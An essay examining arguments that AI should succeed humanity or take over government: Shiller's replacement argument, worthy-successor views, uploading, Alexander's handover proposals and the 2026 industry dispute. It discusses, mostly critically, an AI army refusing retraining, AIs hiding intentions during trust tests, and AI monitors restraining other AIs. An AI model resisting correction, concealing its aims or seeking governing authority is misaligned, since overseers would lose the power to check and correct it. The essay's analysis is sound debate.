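The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, relies on neither kinship nor inevitability. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, love and the enjoyment of art.
2. They will be able to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
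3. Artificial creatures could therefore have much better lives than humans, and each life could use fewer resources.
4. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Land, energy and effort are limited, so whatever sustains humans is unavailable to creatures who would gain more from it.
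6. Humanity could come to an end in relative comfort, at a low cost to the people alive at the time.
7. Once such creatures are possible, then, people should bring about the extinction of their own species and leave the resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation would have fewer children than the last, or one generation would have artificial children instead of biological ones. The artificial children would keep the last humans company. He calls this "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he does not say that anyone must go along with it or that the state may stop people having babies.

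The main moral premise is the fourth step, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it with the example of climate change. If a government burns coal for a century, different people meet and have children at different times, so those who suffer from the heat would never have existed under a cleaner policy. They cannot complain that the policy made them worse off. Yet most people think the policy is wrong, and Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being, whoever happens to live in it. But a rule against choosing the future with less well-being also requires people to choose the one with more. He adds that almost every large policy will do some harm in the far future, so people who counted only harms could hardly do anything.

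To test the conclusion, imagine an island that can support either 100 humans with a well-being of 6 each or 1,000 machines with a well-being of 9 each. Replacing the humans with the machines raises average well-being from 6 to 9 and the total from 600 to 9,000. But nobody is better off, because the humans gain nothing and the machines would otherwise not have existed. A hospital could similarly raise the average health of its patients without making anyone healthier, by sending them home and admitting healthier people.

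Shiller would say that anyone who condemns the coal policy has already accepted this way of counting. But a person can believe that whoever comes to exist should have a decent life, and condemn the policy for causing misery, without thinking that decent lives should make way for excellent ones. However, this view gives no reason to prefer a future of excellent lives to one of merely decent lives, even when the better future requires no sacrifice, and many people would find that hard to accept.

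The principle also applies among humans. If land is scarce and children in one country can expect far better lives than children in another, it would seem good and decent for people in the second country to stop having children. Shiller accepts a comparable consequence for animals. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures, which would end the suffering of wild animals. Some readers will take these results as evidence that a premise is wrong, and Shiller allows that the paper can be read as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its own assumptions by showing that they lead to unacceptable conclusions.

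He also considers whether people could improve themselves instead, but thinks it would be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Kulveit is more hopeful. He thinks people are far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually and especially collectively, and should improve themselves before they consider handing the future to anyone else.

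Shiller's concession about diversity is a more serious problem for his conclusion. He says that if preserving a species has value, people could keep a token number of humans in small communities. His argument then requires only a limit on how much humans consume, not their extinction. In the comments on an essay about successionism, one reader proposes giving everything within a billion light years to people who want ordinary human lives and leaving more distant space to those with grander ambitions. Another rejects the trade as unfair. Still, if machines could flourish elsewhere, they would lose very little by leaving the Earth to humans.

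The claim that living people would lose little is also uncertain. If Scheffler is right about how people would react to the end of humanity, the company of artificial children might not make up for what they lost.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds whose claims to resources and influence would be stronger than any human's, for instance because so many of them could benefit. Once such minds existed, refusing them what they needed might be a serious wrong, but never creating them would wrong no one, since they would not exist to be wronged. Conklin (2023) argues that people are obliged not to create them, because they would endanger both humanity's survival and their own. So someone who accepts Shiller's view of how much a happy machine's life matters could still conclude that people should not create such machines.

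### The charge of speciesism

Shiller expects people to resist his conclusion because they are attached to their own species, and he compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Scott Alexander, 2024) quotes a Business Insider report of the same accusation being made at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, where the Google co-founder Larry Page is said to have called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk reportedly agreed that he was pro-human.

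Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an AI which did not differ from humans in any morally relevant respect would deserve similar consideration. They argue that people would not owe it appreciably less because it was not human, and would probably owe it more because they had made it. Sutton also says, in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves.

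These are reasons to treat conscious machines well, but not to let them replace humanity. A country can accept that foreigners matter as much as its citizens without owing them its territory. Equal consideration justifies replacement only if one adds something like Shiller's premise that the larger or happier population should have the resources.

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams denies that favouring humans resembles racism. Racists usually feel obliged to offer some reason beyond race itself, generally a false one, why people of another race deserve less. But in ordinary morality, someone's being human is itself a reason to help them, and no further reason is needed. Williams also rejects the demand that humans prove they matter to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that things would go better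 if they removed humanity, and thinks the appropriate question for a human being is then "which side are you on?"

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes succession on more personal grounds. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological bodies. But she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to theirs, but she expects most of them to want their own descendants to exist.

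Panickssery says that biology has hardwired her preference for her own kind. A commenter replies that biology has also given him an urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. People can have a drive without endorsing it. A stronger objection is that people have used loyalty to their own kind to excuse slavery and conquest, and that loyalty felt natural to them too.

Partiality does not, however, justify taking what outsiders are entitled to keep. A father may read to his own daughter every night and never to the girl next door, but he may not take the girl's dinner. Slavery and conquest took such things from outsiders, whereas refusing to be replaced does not. Alexander thinks it would be a very strange use of the word to call a Native American racist for wanting English colonists not to wipe out Native Americans.

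So loyalty to humanity can justify people in staying, but not in keeping conscious machines in servitude. It gives less guidance if humans and conscious machines already live together and there is not enough for both, because the machines would then have families, or something like them, and could appeal to loyalty too.

### What a successor would have to be like

Some writers would accept succession, but only by the right kind of machine, which Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls a "worthy successor". In *Richard Ngo*, he describes his interview series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Part of his conversation with Robert Wright (2026) is about succession scenarios to avoid. According to the title of Faggella's *Martin Rees*, the astronomer thinks people should step aside if the machines are conscious.

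In a talk reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared humanity to a torch that carries its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, with forms of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? The comparison treats people as replaceable carriers of something valuable. Someone who thinks that individual people matter, and not only the experiences they have, will reject it whatever they think about AI.

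Alexander asks for more than consciousness. He could accept a future in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art that no human could follow, quarrel about politics and remember their human forebears fondly. He could not accept one in which an unconscious machine turned everything into paperclips. He expects something in between and looks for four things:

- *Consciousness.* This may come with any intelligence powerful enough to outcompete people, or only with a few kinds. Alexander notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.
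- *Individuality.* He would be more willing to accept many distinct beings than a single hive mind. Millions of copies of one model might turn out to be either.
- *Art, philosophy and curiosity.* Any ambitious machine would study physics, because physics is useful. Music may be an accident of how human brains work, and a machine built ruthlessly for one goal might have none.
- *Peaceful intentions.* If an alien fleet came to kill everyone and take the Earth, Alexander would want humans to fight back even if the aliens were conscious and cultured. Beings who would do that, he argues, are not as superior as they think.

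A society can check the last of these only when it may be too late, because a machine that planned to use force would have strong reason to hide its plan. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness either. Alexander concludes that a successor worth trusting will not appear by default and that people have to work to make one.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the successor must be worth more than 90.

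One candidate for a rightful successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of the Earth. People would run the simulation, restarting it if necessary, until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than their own. They would then reveal the real world to its members and hand over control. Before doing so, they could test whether these beings would do the same for another civilisation in that position. This test applies the golden rule to strangers, and it is much stricter than requiring only that they be conscious, since cruel beings can be conscious too.

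Christiano is very unsure how much such successors could be worth. When he forces himself to guess, he says this route could recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by building an unaligned AI, but that more thought might move the figure to 0 or above 90 per cent. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* notes in a summary of his essay that he still prefers an aligned AI.

That preference depends on what one values. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that alignment work may be roughly neutral under total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total well-being, because it is unclear whether unaligned AIs would be less likely to be conscious than aligned ones. For anyone who wants the human species to survive, or who cares mainly about people alive now, alignment is clearly good.

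Kulveit complains that successionists often argue that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as though they had shown that the likely forms are good. Alexander and Christiano do not make this mistake, but a reader of Shiller's paper easily could, because the first two steps of his argument assume that people can choose what the machines will be like.

### Merger and uploading

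People might avoid the choice between humans and machines by becoming machines themselves. According to Vox, Musk has said he created his brain-chip company, Neuralink, to help humanity merge with AI. Others hope to upload their minds.

Alexander doubts that merging humans with AI will work. Surgeons could have implanted swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wanted them to. A chip that does arithmetic is not much better than a handheld calculator, and anything more ambitious would mean rewiring so much of the brain that the result might no longer be the same person. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects merged people to fall behind in the same way. The chess comparison is more useful for judging whether merging would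 keep people in charge than whether a merged life would be enjoyable, since people may want better memories without wanting to win anything.

Panickssery is willing to consider uploading. She accepts gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as happened on the way from apes to humans. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. If uploads of her family really were her family, living equally real lives, only faster, she thinks their descendants might be acceptable heirs. She would want each life along the way to be lived in full, because she values her children for themselves and not only for the grandchildren they might produce.

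The hard question is whether an upload is the same person as the original. Suppose a clinic scans a woman of seventy, and a program with all her memories wakes up while she is still sitting in the chair. She would not agree to die on the grounds that she already lives on as the program. If the scan destroys her brain, no one is left in the chair to object, but it is not obvious that anything else has changed.

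In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) holds that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that posthumanity is a better state than present humanity, and he questions the argument that it would be.

Torres (2026) objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that replacement by digital posthumans is still replacement. Torres thinks the word "successionism" draws attention to people who want separate machines to displace humanity and away from people who want transformed humans to do it. As examples, they cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, who has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that biological humans should die out.

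Torres distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from letting that species replace humanity. A person can accept the first and reject the second, a position Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres considers it implausible because biological humans would be useless to posthumans and would take up resources they wanted.

The objection is right that if everyone uploads, *Homo sapiens* is gone. Whether anyone has been wronged depends on whether they all agreed and whether the uploads are the same people. The prediction about those who stay behind is less certain, since it assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. People spend a good deal of money on nature reserves and on relatives who will never work again. But they have also driven many species to extinction without intending to, so anyone who planned to remain human would want protection that didn't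 depend only on posthumans' goodwill.

### Who holds these views, and why they spread

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who reported on it for Vox in May 2026, could name only the keynote speakers. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

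A biologist told Samuel over drinks that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said he did not mind if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But a sealed library would also preserve human writing, and few people would think it made up for the loss of humanity.

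Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe. Her report is good evidence that some people who build AI hold it and will say so in private. It cannot show how many do, because the guests were not a representative sample and some, like Carson, came to disagree.

Musk seemed to have changed sides when he posted on X on 5 October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer is switched on, loads the main system and then has little left to do. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought the post revealed Musk's true aim. The AI critic Gary Marcus saw it as a sign that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk meant that people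 are building a successor species.

The metaphor makes those readings natural, but the sentence also supports a weaker one. Musk wrote that a certain result would count as success for humanity, not that people should disappear once they had achieved it. Parents can likewise call it a success when their children move away without wanting to die themselves. The post does suggest that he measures humanity's success by what it starts, which is very different from the position he took when he told Page that he was pro-human.

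Kulveit argues that such ideas spread because they relieve several tensions at once. People who build AI usually know the argument that it might destroy humanity, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect, extinction is a dreadful one, and nobody likes to be on the losing side of history. People have also learned from the last few centuries that technology generally makes life better. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, then the builder is a hero, the outcome is good and resistance is pointless.

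Kulveit says this story draws on ideas that were already available, including contempt for humans as mere apes, guilt about what they have done to nature, the campaign against speciesism, the image of AIs as children, and the belief that history has a direction. He thinks people combine such ideas in many ways, and that the combinations that best relieve the discomfort spread furthest, whether or not they are true.

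Kulveit says he is not examining whether successionism is true, and he puts his counter-arguments in an appendix. Why people hold a belief is a separate question from whether it is true, since people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. A patient who badly wants to be healthy may believe that her test results will be clear, and she may be right. Shiller's argument would be no better or worse if everyone who liked it worked for an AI company. One commenter points out that a very similar essay could explain the appeal of worrying about AI safety, and Kulveit replies that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about that too. Panickssery also gives a causal explanation for her own loyalty to her kind.

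The explanation can be a reason to give less weight to other people's enthusiasm. If many AI researchers say that they are at peace with being replaced, this is weaker evidence that replacement is acceptable because they have something to gain from believing it. Kulveit advises pausing over any surprisingly elegant solution to the worry about AI, especially one that makes the person who accepts it a hero.

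## Whether people should hand government to a trustworthy AI

Handover is the deliberate transfer of governing authority to AI systems that people trust to serve human interests. People give up less in a handover than in succession. Nobody is killed, hospitals improve, and the government does more of what people want than any human government has, but people no longer govern.

Handing government to a trustworthy AI is the hard case for anyone who thinks a civilisation that is AI would be a catastrophe, because most of the usual objections no longer apply. People are still there to enjoy the results, and their values shape the future because the AI serves those values. Families and languages carry on. Even Bernard Williams's question about which side one is on gives little guidance, because this AI is on the human side. The remaining objection is that people would lose the power to change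 the rules, and perhaps any way to get it back.

Scott Alexander defends handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines handover as the view that people should put their own interests first, and that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. He complains that critics lump it together with succession, by which he means AIs taking over and killing people or overriding their interests. That description of succession does not fit Shiller's view, which rules out force.

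### Government as a service

Alexander contrasts two views of the state. On the nationalist view, the state expresses the life of a people, and its leader should be one of them so that they can feel good about being in charge. On the liberal view, which he shares, the state exists to help individuals pursue their own goals. It supplies coordination, public order and redistribution, much as a contractor supplies rubbish collection. Towns would use robots if they collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, so he argues that people should also use robot legislators if they supplied better order and coordination. He applies the same argument to the president, since politicians call the president a public servant.

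Comparing government to a contracted service leaves out the customer's power over the contractor. A town that dislikes its rubbish collectors can end their contract without their permission. A government makes the rules about who can dismiss it and has police and soldiers to enforce them. A person can therefore agree that government is a service and still object to a service that its customers cannot cancel.

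Alexander's own five proposals, ordered from weakest to strongest, differ a great deal on that point. The first three and the last show the range.

### From an AI army to an AI god

The weakest proposal, "Kemalist AI", concerns only the armed forces. The name presumably refers to the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. Alexander, like Dean Ball in *These Parchment Barriers*, starts from the premise that rulers depend on workers and soldiers. If AI ended that dependence, whoever commanded the military AI could seize power.

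Military AI has to obey someone, and Alexander thinks every choice of human commander is dangerous. If it obeys the president, the president can stage a coup at any time. If its orders need the approval of the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they can form an oligarchy. Requiring 51 per cent of voters to approve each order personally, using private cryptographic keys, would avoid this. But he does not expect anyone to adopt such a rule, and a country under attack would have little time to count votes. He instead proposes giving the AI soldiers a commitment to democracy, so that they would refuse to join a coup, as loyal human soldiers might refuse.

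The AI gains little authority. Voters still choose the government, and the government still directs the army in ordinary circumstances. The AI takes over the final judgement on whether an order is a lawful command or an attack on democracy. Alexander says societies already leave this judgement to human soldiers, and concedes only that handing it to AI would be more final.

The finality matters more than he acknowledges. Suppose a government wants to retrain the army's AI to fix a fault. If the government can retrain it at will, it can also remove the AI's commitment to democracy and the protection that commitment gave. If the AI can refuse, it has to decide whether the request is an honest repair or the start of a coup, and people cannot overrule it when it gets this wrong. Human soldiers face similar questions, but they answer them separately, so some regiments may join a coup while others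 stay in barracks. A million copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake at the same time. Buying models from several makers would reduce that risk, and a law allowing retraining only after a referendum could leave people some way to undo the arrangement.

"President Claude" is about an AI holding office. An army loyal to democracy would still serve whoever won the elections, and Alexander imagines psychopaths winning them with propaganda that AI has perfected. The smallest remedy he considers is a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. He asks whether the reader would vote for a perfectly aligned future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, if it ran against four human politicians in 2028. This Claude cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, consults anyone wiser than it is, and agrees with the reader's politics more than its rivals do.

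In principle, people could take back the presidency more easily than the army, because a president serves a fixed term. Alexander's order from weak to strong therefore doesn't match how hard each handover would be to undo. In practice, voters might be in the same position as the company board that could overrule its AI only by wrecking the share price. If the AI governed far better than any person could, and no human politician had run anything for twenty years, voters would still have the right to dismiss it, but they would be governed much worse if they did.

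The thought experiment shows that being made of silicon need not disqualify a candidate. As Alexander says, white Americans who voted for Barack Obama can't have cared very much about having a president who looked like them. But he assumes his candidate has virtues that real voters would have to verify. He expects this complaint, and replies that machines already cut straighter edges than any human hand, so they might avoid human moral failings too. However, voters can't check a candidate's honesty the way a carpenter checks an edge with a ruler.

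The "Parliament of Angels" would give every citizen an AI representative. People would train it on their politics by writing essays, answering a questionnaire or naming a pundit they mostly agree with. It would then negotiate with the other representatives and vote as its owner would if they were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours on the job. Alexander wants to avoid corrupt representatives without relying on voters who lack the time to study legislation. An AI representative would read all of a measure before voting, including the deceptive ones that interest groups put on the ballot in California. Alexander caricatures these as an End Homelessness Act that gives one cent to the homeless and $10 billion to the group behind it.

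Citizens could override their AI representatives and vote directly, so formally they would give up almost nothing. But an override is worth less when the vote is on a bargain that took thousands of hours to negotiate and changing one clause might undo the rest. What people think can also differ from what they would think if they knew more. Suppose a farmer supports a tariff, and his representative reads the research and votes against it. The AI may understand his interests better than he does, but he would find it hard to tell it apart from an AI that has stopped listening to him. A company that trained millions of these representatives could also bias them all slightly in one direction.

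Alexander calls the strongest proposal "God". In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes the central passage and takes this to be the version he favours. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The AI would then hold all authority, including the authority to decide whether to give any back. It might return some power on request if it thought this would be good for people, but they would hold that power only with the AI's permission.

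### The plan in AI 2040

Teslo considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. The nonprofit is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier and much bleaker scenario. It offers Plan A, the new scenario's main course of events, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (July 2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls the plan a wish list.

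In the scenario, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly because of a Citizen's Dividend, according to a footnote quoted by a reader of the announcement. A family with $5,000 in savings would end the decade with the equivalent of $1 million. People would find it hardest to refuse handover in a society like this, where nobody has a material complaint. However, the dividend would leave them as dependent as they would be on transfers from the tax office in its final form.

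The ten-year delay helps the case for handover in one respect, by giving researchers more time to find out whether an AI deserves trust before anyone has to rely on the answer.

### Freedom under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), understands freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. The classic example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never stop the slave from marrying, travelling or earning money, but the slave still needs the master's permission to do these things and has good reason to watch the master's mood.

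Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's account to AI in *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master*. He argues that however well a superintelligent machine treated people, it could interfere in their lives without having to answer to them. He compares them to pets with kind owners, and thinks this is a reason to reconsider AI research altogether. Elon Musk makes a similar comparison without drawing that conclusion. Madison Mills of Axios reports in *Scoop* (2026) that he has long expected superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors".

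A defender of handover can answer that people already live under powers they cannot check alone, since a single voter cannot stop a war or a tax rise. Alexander also wants an AI army to be loyal to democracy so that the few humans who would otherwise command it cannot dominate everyone else. If people refuse to let AI guard the constitution, a general may be able to rule without anyone's consent.

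Pettit thinks, however, that a government need not dominate its citizens if they share control over it and can contest what it does. An AI president who has to leave after losing an election meets this condition, at least formally, but an AI that arranges the world as it sees fit does not, because only its own good character limits what it does. So non-domination is a strong objection to the "God" proposal and a much weaker one to an AI that people can dismiss.

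David Estlund objects on grounds of legitimacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them the right to do it. Similarly, a doctor may know what her patient should eat, but she may not control what he eats. Estlund holds that political power must be justifiable to everyone it binds, except those whose objections are unreasonable. Because reasonable people disagree about who is wise enough to rule, superior wisdom does not meet that standard.

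They might disagree less about an AI, since even sceptics might accept that one that had settled several wars and cured a few cancers was the best governor available. Alexander's imagined election gives a more direct answer, because a president who wins a vote gets authority from the voters and not from an intelligence test. But this works only while the voting continues. If people who had been too young to vote on a permanent ruler later asked why they should obey it, Estlund would reject the reply that the AI governs very well.

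Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play in a move to rule by an AI. An employee of a large AI company told her that he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that he was more afraid of everyone dying. She was struck by how casually he said it. He expected a society in which people would be comfortably looked after but would no longer decide its direction, and she cannot see what democracy would mean there. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

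Defenders of a handover can point out that nobody now alive consented to the American constitution, and most people had no hand in writing the one they live under. A parliament of AI representatives might also consult citizens far more closely than elections every four years do. This is a fair reply about how governments are founded. But people put up with constitutions they did not choose partly because they can amend them, campaign against them or leave the country. A complete handover would not only skip the vote but also remove those options.

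Some of what Teslo wants to protect has little to do with results. Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, mentions Alexander's godlike AI alongside a friend who set a record for a computer-assisted run of Pokémon Blue. The friend had never run the game and set the record by prompting Claude for a couple of days. The record stands, but it would be odd to congratulate him on his playing. It might be just as odd to congratulate citizens on the justice of a country that an AI governs perfectly. Alexander could reply that few people enjoy committees, and that most already find their achievements elsewhere while somebody else runs the country. That is true most of the time, but it fits less well with the history of people who went to prison for the vote, who wanted more than competent administration.

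### Finding out whether an AI deserves trust

All these objections grant that the AI is as good as its defenders hope. Alexander's strongest proposal requires people to satisfy themselves that it is, and Teslo replies that it is unclear how they ever could.

Supporters of giving AI more authority, according to Mills, point to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. Government might earn trust in the same way, through a long record of good decisions. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how far such a record would go. If an AI makes no bad decision in *n* independent trials, then, with about 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate is no higher than

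3 / *n*.

An AI that makes no bad decisions in 3,000 trials could still make them at a true rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an AI government would make about ten bad decisions in 10,000 comparable ones.

A car maker can tolerate that failure rate because each crash harms a few people and engineers can recall the model. Citizens could also tolerate it from a government they could dismiss. After an irrevocable handover, one of the ten bad decisions might be impossible to undo.

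The calculation is also too generous because it assumes that the trials resemble what comes later, when the AI might be hiding its intentions during them. Researchers could fake a handover and watch what the AI did, but an AI much cleverer than they are might realise it was fake.

Defenders can reply that voters do not verify human candidates either. Alexander thinks that fifty more years of political decline at the recent pace would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation, so keeping humans in charge is not safe either. Researchers can also test an AI in thousands of invented crises and examine its inner workings, which human politicians would not allow.

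But people designed constitutions for rulers they did not trust. Constitutions limit terms, divide powers, and leave officials free to refuse the worst orders. Bad presidents also die eventually. A complete handover would remove all these protections, so its supporters need far more certainty about the AI than any constitution has required about a human being.

### The dispute of November 2026

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the AI industry already expect human primacy to end. He calls this expectation "the silent consensus" in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not necessarily the company's. His example is a firm whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the capital better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so the firm's owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the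 AI. If competition forces other firms to follow, the market may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Ball opposes this outcome. He defended "human chauvinism" in his Harvard lecture of 22 October on the grounds that humans built society and that AI would be joining a human conversation, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*.

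On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Her report is evidence that some employees hold this view, but not of how many. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI in public and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

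Rival executives had been rejecting the idea in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amanda Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. Ball told Mills that the expectation of a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people who hold it do not always think a handover would be good.

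Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and he too called handing government to AI a terrible idea. He argued that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster or better decisions, and that even if they were right, efficiency would not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. This is close to Estlund's point about experts. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed the silent consensus. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

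Amodei also separated governing from automating tasks, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He has mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He expects such uses to save many lives, but he would consider slowing or stopping some of them to protect jobs. He also wants limits on AI's freedom to build more powerful AI.

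The distinction is sound in the clear cases, since a car that chooses its own route does not govern its passengers. Some of Amodei's earlier remarks, collected by Mills, are harder to classify. In February he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Alexander asks whom such weapons would obey, and that question makes firing them look like more than a task. Deciding who gets what is also a large part of what governments do, and in a 2024 essay Amodei sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps by standards derived from human values.

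He offered that economy as one possibility, and he has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even where they make worse decisions than an AI would. His remarks do not show that he favours handing government to AI, but they illustrate how it could happen without anyone proposing it, if people automated one task after another and each step seemed reasonable.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay, so her estimate is probably based more on impression than on counting.

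Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, sided with Amodei on this. The accusation has some force, but Anthropic also sells systems that take on longer and longer pieces of work. Every executive in the dispute had a reason to reject handover in public, whatever they believed. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear talk of handover is feeding a political backlash.

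### Whether any alternative is stable

Rejecting handover is easier than saying what should replace it. Some opponents think every alternative is worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligence at all. A good argument for this view is that most people lose their influence whether a few people or many control the AI. If a few people control a superintelligence, they have the means to rule everyone else, as Alexander warns. If control is spread among many owners, each can gain an advantage by letting the AI decide more, as in Ball's example of the firm.

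The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that people should keep control and that AI can help them do it. He would use AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems, and keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become capable of endangering the world. But he expects people to lose control quickly if the industry continues as it is.

Barak's proposal requires less trust than handover does. A monitor only has to detect a problem and alert a person, and monitors from different makers can check one another. If one fails, people still have the authority to shut things down. But the aligned systems have to keep their lead, which probably means capping how fast the most capable systems improve, and nobody has shown how to set or enforce such a cap. People also have to understand the monitors' reports. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within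 five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

If humans keep control of AI, someone must also supervise the people who control it. The Harvard Salient, in a hostile account of Ball's lecture, says that he would restrict knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, relying more on agreements and incentives than on direct regulation. It objects that this would create a monopoly and harm everyone else. Even if that is unfair to Ball, measures that keep dangerous AI from most people tend to concentrate control of it among a few. Human control would then need courts, legislatures and rival agencies strong enough to restrain those few. Otherwise it would become the oligarchy that made handing government to an AI look attractive.

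Holding off on building superintelligence may not be stable either. *AI 2040* also includes Plan S, a far longer delay, and one of its authors says in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S might be even better than Plan A. A critic in the same discussion argues that limits on giant data centres would fail if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. He would restrict the spread of such research as governments restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons, and would station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant replies that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

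The longer delay would at least give people time to change. One participant hopes they could use it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people would make the decision about superintelligence. The author doubts that most people would adopt the technology to do this in less than two generations, and worries that a clever minority might race to superintelligence faster.

If "stable" means lasting without anyone's effort, probably no alternative to handover is stable. Democracy isn't either, but people in some countries have kept it going for a long time by repairing it. It seems more useful to compare what happens when each arrangement fails. If a treaty breaks down or a monitor misses something, people may still have the time and the means to try again, though a bad enough failure would be final. If they hand everything to an AI that turns out to be untrustworthy, they have given up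 the means of correcting it.

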